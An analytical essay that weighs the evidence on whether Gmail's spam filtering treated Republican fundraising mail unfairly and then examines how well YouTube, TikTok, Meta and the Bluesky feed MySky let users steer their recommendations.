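In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's Senate and House campaign committees (NRSC and NRCC) complained to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. In *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022) they argued that Google had in effect given the Democrats a free service. They wrote that Gmail marked Republican mail as spam at a rate more than 820 per cent higher than Democratic mail, but the rate was 8.2 times as high, or about 720 per cent higher. They also used a ratio for Outlook (27 per cent) but gave the gap for Yahoo in percentage points (14), so the three figures cannot be compared.

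Ratios are a poor choice here because they depend on whether one counts the mail that a service hid or the mail that it delivered. Counting delivered mail, Outlook was more lopsided than Gmail. Outlook delivered 24.6 per cent of Republican messages to the inbox and 4.2 per cent of Democratic ones, so a Republican message was almost six times as likely to get there. On Gmail, a Democratic message was 2.8 times as likely to reach the inbox as a Republican one.

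The committees allowed only two explanations, that Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors' or that Google was favouring Democrats. Google had replied that Gmail adjusts to its users' preferences. The committees answered that the study had tested this and found that the gap remained. But the study tested only how each account's actions affected its own mail. A central filter also learns from everyone else's reports, and the researchers had no data on those. Gmail may simply have filtered an untouched account's mail according to reports from millions of other users.

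Journalists made mistakes in both directions. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported the 59-point gap as "more than 50% more likely", which greatly understates it. Fortune (2022) gave the spam rates as roughly 10 and 77 per cent, which are upper limits from the paper's introduction, not its averages. Krebs (2025), a security journalist who thinks the filters were doing their job, called the paper a debunked study by political consultants. The researchers in fact worked in a university computer science department, and the serious objections concern what their figures mean, not whether they counted correctly.

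According to Fox News, the three committees also claimed that Gmail had cost Republican candidates over $2 billion since 2019. They based the claim on the same study, which used accounts that did not belong to potential donors. The conservative commentator Erickson wrote in *This is Disrespectful and Not Working* that the commission had rejected the complaint.

In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent millions of RNC emails to spam folders, particularly at the end of each month, when political groups send more. The study found that Gmail marked a larger share of mail as spam in weeks when more of it arrived, with nearly the same correlation for Democratic mail (0.45) as for Republican mail (0.44). A burst of end-of-month appeals could therefore have triggered the filter without anyone at Google choosing the timing.

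### The same email with a different link

In 2025, Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients, ran a better test by sending emails that were identical except for the donation link. One version linked to WinRed, the Republican Party's main online fundraising platform, and the other to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. According to the conservative site Townhall, Gmail sent the WinRed version to spam with a warning and delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox.

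The test works like the removal tests for explanations described earlier. If the firm reported its results correctly, the link caused the difference. Matching in the 2020 data, however thorough, could not have established that.

However, the test doesn't show why the link mattered. Gmail might have treated WinRed links as suspicious because Republicans use them, or because the mail that usually carries them had a bad record. A version of the email that linked to a non-political site whose mail had an equally bad record could have helped to separate these explanations. If Gmail had delivered that version, WinRed's record could hardly have been the whole reason. If Gmail had sent it to spam too, a bad record would have been enough to explain the result without politics. An independent repeat would also be stronger evidence than a test by a firm with clients in the dispute.

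The *New York Post* reported the firm's findings on 13 August 2025. On 28 August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned Google's chief executive in a letter that partisan treatment of "comparable messages or messengers" might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Critics replied that the government should not police a private company's editorial decisions. Krebs quotes one of them, Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who argues that the First Amendment forbids this.

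Krebs's own evidence bears on whether WinRed and ActBlue mail is "comparable". Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company, monitors spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for correspondence. Mail that reaches a trap suggests that the sender collected addresses without permission, bought a list or failed to clean up an old one. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed mail hit the company's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue mail. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, told Krebs that his traps showed the same pattern.

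This is good evidence that the two platforms' mail differed in a way that spam filters commonly take into account. It is weaker evidence of how much worse WinRed's practices were, because the hits are not adjusted for the number of messages sent. A platform whose clients sent four times as much mail to equally good lists would have hit the traps four times as often. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps are at old web domains that once had real owners, so some hits may come from mail to people who signed up long ago and whose addresses later lapsed. Dijkxhoorn thinks it more likely that senders bought their lists.

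### One blocklist, many filters

The operator of a list such as SURBL records which web domains appear in messages that reach its traps, and lists a domain when it has enough evidence that spammers use it. An email provider's filter then extracts the domain from each link in an incoming message and checks it against the list. A match counts as evidence of spam even if the message's wording is faultless, and may be enough to send the message to the junk folder. Dijkxhoorn says that SURBL does not consider whether the content is political.

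This method works poorly when many senders share a domain. Suppose 300 campaigns use the same donation platform and ten of them mail to bought lists. Those ten can get the platform's domain listed, and the other 290 then have trouble reaching people who asked to hear from them. American campaigns are unusually exposed to this because each party relies heavily on one platform. Listing that platform's domain can therefore affect almost entirely one party's mail, even though the rule does not depend on party.

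A shared list also causes separate filters to make the same mistakes. Buzzetti, in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, names Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL as the four companies that decide whether a campaign's link reaches its supporters. Suppose each of four providers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a given sender. If their errors are independent, all four will wrongly block the sender in about one in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴). If they all follow a single list with the same 5 per cent error rate, this rises to one in 20.

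The providers may all use the same list without having agreed to do so, or even knowing that the others use it. A sender refused by all four may think that each company judged her mail separately, or that they are conspiring against her, when all four have relied on the same list entry. The recipient sees nothing, and cannot correct a mistake by switching between these providers. One advantage of a shared list is that removing a wrong entry corrects every filter that uses it.

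How far this happened to political mail is uncertain. In 2020 Gmail's filter favored one party and Outlook's and Yahoo's favored the other, so any lists they shared did not dominate their decisions. The 2025 link test concerned Gmail. According to research described in The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), Google stopped using SURBL that September, and Gmail's placement of Republican mail then returned to normal. This and the link test make the blocklist the most likely cause of the 2025 problem, but they do not prove it, because the FTC's letter and the publicity came at almost the same time and either side may have changed other things too.

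### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 16 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the RNC's lawsuit. The RNC had argued that its spam rate was within Google's suggested limits, and that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it sent more mail before the November 2022 election. The last point counts against volume as the only cause, but the court did not have to decide what had caused the diversions.

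In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the law professor Goldman (2026) reviews the RNC's claims. The RNC said that Gmail was like a railway, which must carry everyone's goods on equal terms. The court found the comparison imperfect and saw no authority for applying California's rules on carriers to email. The RNC also claimed that Google negligently interfered with its fundraising. The court held that the RNC had not shown the necessary special relationship with Google, the harm it suffered, or how Google caused that harm, and added that a duty of care might deter useful spam filtering. A claim under California's civil rights law failed because the RNC was neither a Gmail user nor a prospective one. The court refused to order Google to stop the practice because the RNC itself said that it had ended in October 2022.

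Goldman, who is openly scornful of the RNC, adds his own view that the evidence of partisan bias has never been credible. He does not report this as part of the court's reasoning. The court ruled on Google's legal obligations to the RNC without deciding why Gmail had filtered the mail.

In March 2026 Townhall (2026) reported a new study by Inbox.GOP which, in its view, refuted Google's denials. Inbox.GOP said it had opened and clicked on all the content equally, which guards against the objection that its test accounts had shown more interest in one party. But in 2020 opening mail had hardly affected the filters, and other users may still have reported one party's mail as spam more often. If Gmail was still holding back Republican mail in early 2026, SURBL cannot have been the only cause.

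### The estimate of $117 million

Researchers at the University of Iowa and the University of Alabama compared donations during two periods in 2025, when Gmail diverted Republican campaign mail, with what they would otherwise have been. They found that first-time donations fell in those periods and estimated the total loss at $117 million. Google disputes their methodology, The Blaze reports.

Any such estimate depends on how much people would have given if the mail had arrived, which nobody can observe. Suppose, for illustration, that donors gave $383 million while the filter was diverting mail, and that a model predicts they would have given $500 million otherwise. The estimated loss is then $117 million. If the prediction is too high by $50 million, or a tenth, the real loss is $67 million, more than two fifths below the estimate.

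Republican donations might also have fallen for other reasons. Erickson blames consultants who wear out small donors with incessant appeals. He cites figures from *Politico* that about 1.5 million people had given through WinRed so far in the 2026 election cycle, compared with 2.2 million at the same point in 2022, while ActBlue's donors rose from 4.9 million to roughly 6.6 million. Gmail's filter can hardly account for all of that. But a long decline in goodwill does not easily explain a drop confined to particular periods, especially if it ended when the mail reached inboxes again. The fall in first-time donations also fits the filtering explanation, since established donors may already have moved a campaign's mail out of spam, and Gmail responds strongly when users do that.

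Even if the $117 million figure is exactly right, it is not evidence of motive. Hiding requests for money will reduce donations whether the provider wanted to hurt a party or followed a blocklist, correct or not. The Blaze, which is sympathetic to the Republicans' complaint, accepts that the research does not establish political bias.

The amount of money raised also does not show whether recipients wanted the mail. In *Hook and Squeeze*, data4democracy matched federal records of more than 300 million donations with voters' ages and found that the people who gave in response to Democratic fundraising spam were overwhelmingly elderly. One 85-year-old man had made more than 7,800 donations, worth over $648,000. Spam traps can detect senders with bad address lists, but not senders that pressure people who once signed up. ActBlue's better record with the traps therefore does not prove that filters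 were right to deliver all the mail that linked to it.

### Letting verified campaigns through

Google announced a different approach, the Gmail Verified Sender Program, on a help page in August 2026. The program began on 8 September, less than two months before the midterm elections. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) explains that candidates, parties and other political committees of any persuasion can avoid the usual spam filtering if they meet Google's verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent.

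Google measures the rate over a rolling 14 days, according to The Blaze's *Gmail is about to fill your inbox with political spam* (2026). A committee that exceeds the limit may lose its privileges for seven days or permanently. Committees must also include an unsubscribe button and may not send unsolicited mail. Users can still unsubscribe, report a message as spam, or create a rule that deletes a sender's mail.

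The scheme replaces an unexplained judgment with a spam rate that a sender can check. It also makes that rate more informative. People cannot report a message as spam if they never see it, so a campaign may have a low spam rate because most of its mail goes to the spam folder. Once the mail reaches the inbox, recipients can judge it themselves, but they also have to do the sorting that the filter used to do.

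The 0.3 per cent limit is less strict than it looks. A committee that sends a million messages can receive just under 3,000 reports and stay within it. If only one annoyed recipient in 50 reports the mail, a rate of 0.3 per cent means 15 per cent were annoyed. A committee can also hide bad lists among good ones. Suppose nine tenths of its mail goes to keen supporters, who report 0.1 per cent of it, and one tenth goes to strangers on a bought list, who report 2 per cent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 per cent, which is within the limit. The rule against unsolicited mail forbids using the bought list, but its use can't be detected from the overall spam rate. Opponents might also abuse the limit by signing up for a campaign's mail in order to report it.

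### What Google could have explained

Google explained only the system as a whole. A spokesperson told Snopes, for *Is Gmail ‘Actively Suppressing’ Emails from Republicans?*, that Gmail classified emails by users' behaviour and feedback, not senders' behaviour. By 2025 that explanation was at best incomplete, because a blocklist records what senders do, and nothing about the users had changed in Targeted Victory's test. A critic who compared the statement with the test had some reason to think that Google was hiding something, even if it had left out only a routine security check.

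An explanation for each individual message would have done more. But spammers have Gmail accounts too, so they would see anything Google tells recipients. In *Political Spam*, Slawson (2024) describes providers and spammers as locked in a "cat-and-mouse game" that the providers are unlikely ever to win. How much an explanation would help spammers depends on how detailed it is. The table is based on the assumption that SURBL's listing was the reason in 2025.

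| Possible disclosure | What it would have settled | What a spammer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Gmail applies the same signals to all senders" | Nothing about a particular message | Nothing |
| "In spam because SURBL lists the site it links to" | Why the two test emails went to different folders | That it is time to use another site |
| Trap hits per million messages, for WinRed and for ActBlue | Whether the two platforms had comparable records | Very little |
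| The addresses of the traps | Whether the hits came from bought lists or old sign-ups | Which addresses to delete before mailing everyone else |

The middle two would probably have been enough for the 2025 dispute. They would have moved the argument from Google's politics to WinRed's record, which could be judged on figures. The reason on each message would help a spammer somewhat. He can already find out much the same by sending himself two versions of an email, as Targeted Victory did, but the printed reason would save him that work on every message, which matters to someone who changes sites daily. Publishing the trap addresses would be a serious mistake, because a sender could remove them from a bought list and look respectable.

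The gap in 2020 would have been harder to explain. If Gmail's filter had learned it from users' reports, Google may not have been able to identify a single link or word as the cause. It would have had to show how often recipients complained about each party's mail, and that it treated senders with similar complaint rates alike. Google could have published these figures for groups of senders without revealing the signals that spammers most want to know.

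People would also have had to believe the explanation. Dijkxhoorn says that when WinRed asked why some of its sites had been marked as a risk by SURBL, he suggested likely causes, and WinRed answered only that SURBL was interfering with American elections. WinRed did not respond to Krebs's request for comment, so this is one side's account. But a campaign that already suspects a filter's operator has little reason to accept the operator's word about its traps, and would need someone else to check the counts. Buzzetti argues that even legitimate filtering leaves a few companies with unaccountable power over political communication. Even an accurate explanation would not have reduced that power, though it would have given a wrongly listed campaign something specific to appeal against.

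## YouTube's feedback buttons put to a test

In the 2020 study of political email, Gmail sent very little of this mail to spam for users who kept moving it back to the inbox. YouTube gives users four similar ways to correct its recommender. They can click "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a suggested video, click "Dislike" on the page where a video plays, or remove a video from their watch history. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky tested all four on real users' accounts and found that even the most effective one prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations.

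Mozilla was campaigning for changes to YouTube's recommender at the time. It had collected complaints about unwanted videos in its 2019 YouTube Regrets campaign and published a first investigation in 2021. Tubefilter (2022) also points out that Mozilla's Firefox browser competes with Chrome, which is made by YouTube's owner, Google. But the study was a randomised experiment, which is harder to slant than a collection of complaints.

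### One button, six groups

The volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the four signals that its own controls send. In the fifth, the button sent nothing, like a placebo. The sixth group had no new button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier button leads people to give more feedback.

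Without random assignment, the comparison would have been weak evidence of the buttons' effects. People who choose "Don't recommend channel" may be angrier than people who choose "Dislike", or may watch different videos, and either difference could affect what YouTube recommends next.

Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 volunteers, who received about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. Of these volunteers, 6,147 rejected at least one video with the new button, roughly a third of those who had it. They rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each.

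### Counting what a click prevented

Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended the same channel's list of the scariest opening scenes.

Mozilla had enough information about the videos to analyse 163 million pairs. Research assistants from the University of Exeter judged how similar the videos were in 44,434 of the pairs, and Mozilla used their judgments to train a model that estimated similarity for the rest. The model classified about 2.3 per cent of the pairs in the placebo group as bad.

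The share of bad recommendations that a signal prevented is the difference between the placebo group's rate and the signal group's rate, divided by the placebo group's rate. If 20 of every 1,000 pairs are bad in the placebo group and 15 of every 1,000 are bad in the signal group, the signal prevented (20 − 15) / 20, or 25 per cent, of bad recommendations.

Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. With a placebo rate of 23 bad recommendations in 1,000, the most effective option would leave about 13 and the least effective about 20.

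These percentages may be slightly too low. According to a note in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the comparison used only the pairs that the assistants had judged. Mozilla had selected most of those pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so 22 per cent of them were bad. Mozilla argues that the groups can still be compared, but a sample with so many bad pairs makes the differences look smaller. Suppose the true rates of bad pairs are 25 in 1,000 for the placebo group and 13 in 1,000 for another, so the signal prevents 48 per cent. If the assistants see all the bad pairs and a tenth of the others, the rates in their sample are 20.4 and 11.6 per cent, and the signal seems to prevent only 43 per cent.

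### Whether users felt in control

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension and asked them to recall a time they had tried to control their recommendations. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports that 39.3 per cent of those who had used YouTube's controls saw no change, 27.6 per cent saw a change and 23.0 per cent had mixed experiences. About half of these users had therefore noticed at least some effect, although the study's headline finding was that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations "at all".

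Among people with mixed experiences, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually returned. Others said that YouTube stopped showing a channel they had blocked but recommended near-identical videos from other channels. Some had stopped watching videos they liked, because they feared that YouTube would recommend too many more. Users of the art recommender CHIP similarly gave lower ratings to Asian art they liked.

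Mozilla acknowledges that these people do not represent YouTube's users and that many probably already had a grievance. The survey also asked about their past efforts, not the new button, so it cannot show how many people in the placebo group felt that their button was working. That would have been a good test of whether people need actual control to feel in control.

### YouTube's reply

A YouTube spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told the *New York Times* that the study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the company said that its controls stop a particular video or channel, not an entire topic. If so, the button can work as intended and a user may still see a second horror list from a different channel.

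One fair objection to the way Mozilla measured unwanted recommendations is that a viewer may reject a video because she has already seen it or dislikes the presenter, and still want others on the same subject. Similarity is also partly subjective. A post on the blogs of Mozilla and the consultancy Thoughtworks gives the example of videos about two different games, which may look alike to someone with no interest in games. Mozilla accepts that one click should not necessarily suppress a whole topic. In an earlier post, it noted that YouTube did not explicitly recommend "Dislike" for stopping unwanted recommendations.

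The reply doesn't explain all of the results. In the placebo group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. In the "Don't recommend channel" group, about 0.1 per cent did. The button therefore removed roughly three quarters of these videos, much better than 43 per cent, but by YouTube's own account it should have removed them all. Some came back within a week. Mozilla could not rule out that people had found the channel through search and watched it again, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

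YouTube's description of the controls also supports one of Mozilla's complaints. If none of the controls acts on a topic, a viewer who wants no more horror cannot ask for that directly, for example by typing it in plain words.

The volunteers' enthusiasm is a smaller problem for the experiment than for the survey. Mozilla assigned them to groups at random, so their shared dislike of YouTube's recommendations cannot explain the differences between groups. But the controls might work better or worse for people with other viewing habits. Volunteers could also keep using YouTube's own buttons during the study. If people in the placebo group did so, they would have had fewer bad recommendations than people who gave no feedback at all, and Mozilla's figures would understate the buttons' effect.

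### The missing comparison feed

A single user could not have found this out from her own screen. To measure the effect of clicking "Not interested", she would have to compare the feed she sees afterward with the feed YouTube would have shown her if she hadn't clicked, but she never sees that second feed.

Comparing the feed before and after a click is a poor way to measure the click's effect, because feeds change anyway. Mozilla found that videos similar to a rejected one became rarer over time, while the effect of the controls did not change significantly. Suppose cooking videos make up 30 of a user's 1,000 recommendations before she clicks and 20 of the next 1,000. She may think the click removed ten, but if the number would have fallen to 22 anyway, the click removed only two. If she instead clicks just before Christmas, when cooking videos would have risen to 40, and the number stays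 at 30, she will conclude that the click did nothing, although it prevented ten of the 40.

Even with both feeds in front of her, she would struggle to see an effect as small as 11 per cent. If bad recommendations normally make up 2.3 per cent of the feed, she would need about 52,000 recommendations from each feed to detect it by the usual statistical standards. An effect of 43 per cent would take about 2,800. Mozilla's volunteers received about 25,000 each on average, over as much as seven months. The placebo group supplied the missing comparison for thousands of people at once, which made small effects detectable, but it shows only the average effect and not whether the button worked for any one of them.

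The reasons a platform displays may not help either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an analysis of the explanations TikTok gives for showing a video. Many were generic, such as the video being popular in the user's country. Others mentioned things the user had not done, such as commenting on a similar video.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can control everything an automated account does, which makes comparisons cleaner. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 such accounts in August 2022. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or left-wing politics, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using one method. A control group only refreshed the homepage.

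Liu and colleagues report that "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88 per cent on average. To make the two studies easier to compare, the last column of the table shows their results recalculated with Mozilla's formula, using the accounts that only refreshed the page in place of the placebo group.

| Control | Prevented, Mozilla's volunteers | Prevented, simulated users' homepages |
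|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 47% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 79% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 57% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 90% |

The studies nearly agree on "Don't recommend channel", but "Not interested" came last in Mozilla's study and first in the one with simulated users. A likely reason is that the simulated users rejected one topic repeatedly and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected a handful of videos on any subject and carried on watching. The simulated users also had short viewing histories, which may be easier to outweigh. Each figure in the last column rests on only about 200 recommendations, but chance can hardly explain a gap between 11 and 90 per cent.

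The simulated users' results also contradict part of YouTube's reply. After repeated clicks on "Not interested", accounts saw fewer videos on the topic even from channels they had never rejected, so the button affected more than one video or channel. "Don't recommend channel" worked more as YouTube described, since nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels the account had not rejected.

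None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla had also found the controls less effective there than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues suggest that those recommendations depend more on the current video than on the user's earlier feedback.

Few people use the buttons as persistently as the simulated users did. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent American adults who use YouTube, 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that over 95 per cent of the users it analysed had reported at most one in 100 of the videos they saw. People give more feedback when a button is easier to reach. Mozilla's volunteers with the new button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those without it, excluding people who gave feedback more than 50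 times.

### Copying an account on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came closer to producing the missing feed. They copied a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts by imitating the data that the app sends when someone watches a video. In a check, the copies received about as many cooking videos as the original did. They could then treat the copies differently and compare the results.

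In the first test, the researchers trained an account on cooking videos and made six copies of it. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them but marked each one "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for the pair that kept watching, 16 per cent for the pair that skipped, and 4.75 per cent for the pair that used the button. The researchers describe the last figure as a decrease of 84.4 per cent compared with watching. But someone tired of cooking videos would probably skip them anyway, and compared with skipping, "Not interested" reduced cooking's share of the feed by about 70 per cent.

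Kaplan and colleagues then did 15 more runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of them. Next, some of the accounts started watching the topic again. In five of the 15 runs, an account that had used the button then received significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept clicking it. The same happened in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped. Recommending more of the topic was arguably right, since watching a video is evidence of interest. But someone trying to give up betting might want the click to keep working even if they lapse and watch a betting video.

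The researchers caution that real users have several interests and are less consistent, so they may get worse results. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

These later results weaken the claim that the buttons barely work. They suggest that repeatedly clicking the buttons on videos about one topic can remove most such videos from a main feed, while Mozilla's estimate is better evidence of the effect of occasional clicks. It is unknown whether Mozilla's exact figures still hold for YouTube, because both tests of YouTube's buttons used data from 2022 and the newest audit covers TikTok.

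Official audits do not fill this gap. EU law requires audits of the controls that large platforms give users over their recommenders. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors at the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an influence. That test does not require the influence to be large, so a button that prevents 11 per cent of unwanted videos would pass.

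## Feeds that take instructions in plain words

The YouTube controls that Mozilla tested in 2022 did not let viewers type requests such as "no more horror". Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has since introduced tools that accept such requests. A language model interprets the request, and the ranker weighs it together with what the user watches and likes. Some of the tools also show users what the recommender has inferred about them. The main uncertainty is what happens to a request when the user keeps watching what she asked to see less of.

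### What Meta introduced

Instagram opened "Your Algorithm" to all its American users in December 2025, after a trial that began in October, Social Media Today reported. Users can tap an icon above Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, to see a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from their behaviour. They can add or remove topics, or tap one to see examples of the videos it covers. By June 2026 the tool also covered the main feed and the Explore page, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

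The version on Threads, Meta's text-based network, grew out of a joke in which users addressed posts to "Dear Threads algo" and asked for more of one thing or less of another. Leech reports in *How to train your algorithm* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded in December 2025 by announcing a test in which such posts would change the writer's feed. Meta launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, a request lasts three days, and other users can adopt it by reposting it. Meta suggested using the feature to see more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television series the user has not watched yet.

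Anyone can read a "Dear Algo" request posted from a public profile, so the tool is awkward for someone who wants fewer posts about gambling or an illness. "Your Algo", which Threads added in June, takes private requests and lets the user set them to last one, three or seven days.

Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook already had a simpler topic control. Meta extended it for the main feed and Reels on 13 October 2026. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* describes a menu with a list of interests, a list of topics the user does not want, and a box where she can describe the feed she would like. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when she marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta says in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations respond within the same session.

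### From a sentence to a ranking

Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, gives an example of a request that is easier to say than to set in a menu: "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos". It combines a source, a subject and a format. A language model has to turn the request into something the ranker can use, mainly topics to favour or avoid.

The system then has to recognise which posts belong to those topics, and it can get this wrong. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes how its reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic and later saw a clip tagged "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing.

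Suppose 1,000 posts are candidates for a user's feed, and 100 of them are disaster videos. The program correctly labels 80 of these, but it also labels 30 other posts as disaster videos, including the local newspaper's reports on flood defences. Even if the ranker then removed every labelled post, as the user requested, 20 disaster videos could still appear, and she would lose 30 posts she might have wanted. As with a spam filter's mistakes, she would notice only the videos that got through.

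The last step is ranking, which uses the request alongside signals mentioned in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, such as how the user has engaged with similar content. Meta says it combines the text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", which it infers from thousands of signals. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that users can therefore influence the recommendations, but Facebook's ranking systems still determine what appears.

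Meta published a more technical explainer in November. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that the system gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Without a boost like this, a user who had just taken up snowboarding might see little of it, because her viewing history would favour her old interests. Once the boost ends, how much snowboarding she sees probably depends on what she watches.

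Engadget found that Instagram's version refused to take "ads" as something to see less of, or "posts from people I follow" as an interest. A user who swaps celebrity gossip for snowboarding may spend just as long in the app, but showing her fewer ads would cost Meta money. Showing her more posts from accounts she follows may also cost it money. Leech quotes Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as saying that people use the app a lot less when a chronological feed is the default.

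### Asking for less and watching anyway

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks the reader to imagine that a friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks you read and watch everything you can find about it. The results are reassuring and you lose interest, but your feed may keep showing you material about the illness. Trattner says people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true, and viewing time does not reliably show which.

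When Meta described Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons in 2022, it noted that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. A system that combines requests with behaviour can settle such conflicts in several ways.

Suppose a feed shows posts that score at least 5 points. Disaster videos score 6 for one user because of what she has watched, and she asks for fewer. Over the next two weeks, friends send her links to six disaster videos. Each one she watches raises the score of all other disaster videos by half a point.

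| What the ranker does with the request | Score on the first day | After two weeks, none watched | After two weeks, six watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 4 points for good | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Takes off 4 points, halving the deduction every week | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Excludes the topic | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

On the first day, all three rankers keep disaster videos out of her feed. With the permanent deduction, the videos return only if she watches the ones her friends send, while with the fading deduction they return whatever she does. If she sees them again after two weeks, she cannot tell from her screen whether the deduction faded or her own viewing outweighed it.

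A feed that always obeyed a user's words could serve her badly too, for example if she asked for more documentaries and then skipped every one. A feed can also give too much weight to behavior. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people wanted more diverse views in the long run, but recommenders gave priority to their past clicks.

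The argument for giving a user's written request more weight is strongest when she expects to lapse, as someone trying to give up betting might. If watching one betting video cancels the request, it fails when she needs it. In some of Kaplan and colleagues' runs on TikTok, the effect of "Not interested" weakened in this way.

Trattner proposes different rules for different requests. "Show less" could keep adapting to the user's behaviour, provided she understands that. A pause or removal should last for its stated period unless she deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. He also wants platforms to show how they interpreted a request so that the user can correct them. In the example above, a message such as "We will show you fewer posts about floods, fires and earthquakes" might have warned her about the flood defences.

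Requests on Threads last for a fixed term, so users know when one will end, but not whether it will outweigh their behaviour until then. Fixed terms suit a temporary interest, such as a basketball final, better than a lasting problem, such as gambling. Someone who wanted to keep betting out of her feed would have to renew a seven-day request every week.

### Why a list of topics does not explain a post

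The topic list in "Your Algorithm" shows the user's profile. If it lists an interest she does not have, such as cast-iron pans, she can remove the entry directly, which users of the art recommender CHIP could not do.

However, she cannot tell from the list why a particular post appeared. Suppose "cooking" is on her list and the feed shows her three of the 2,000 recent cooking videos available. All 2,000 match the topic, so something else must have determined which three she saw, perhaps their length, their popularity or a friend's comment.

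Some of the ranker's inputs are not about her interests. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a prediction of how informative a post is, and one of the signals behind that prediction comes entirely from a language model. A post could rank highly partly because it is predicted to be informative, and the topic list would not show this.

A cooking video might have appeared for reasons unconnected with the entry "cooking". Checking this would require ranking the same posts again without the entry. The user can delete the entry, but by the time she next opens the app, the available posts and her recent viewing will both have changed. The list is therefore useful for correcting a profile, but it is not a faithful explanation of any one recommendation.

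### MySky, a feed that displays its ranking

MySky comes closer to showing the algorithm itself. It is a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose between feeds. Its makers are Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presented it in September 2026. By the end of August more than 60,000 people were already using it, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

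MySky can draw on posts by people the user follows, posts those people have liked, authors and topics the user has engaged with, and posts that are popular elsewhere on the network. It then ranks the posts, partly by whether they seem constructive. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray describes a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process exactly as it runs, and the makers say that users can also change it.

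If the panel works as described, it could show users things that a topic list cannot. A user who wonders why her feed is full of posts from strangers could learn that it draws heavily on posts liked by people she follows. She could then change that source, whereas editing her topics would not have helped.

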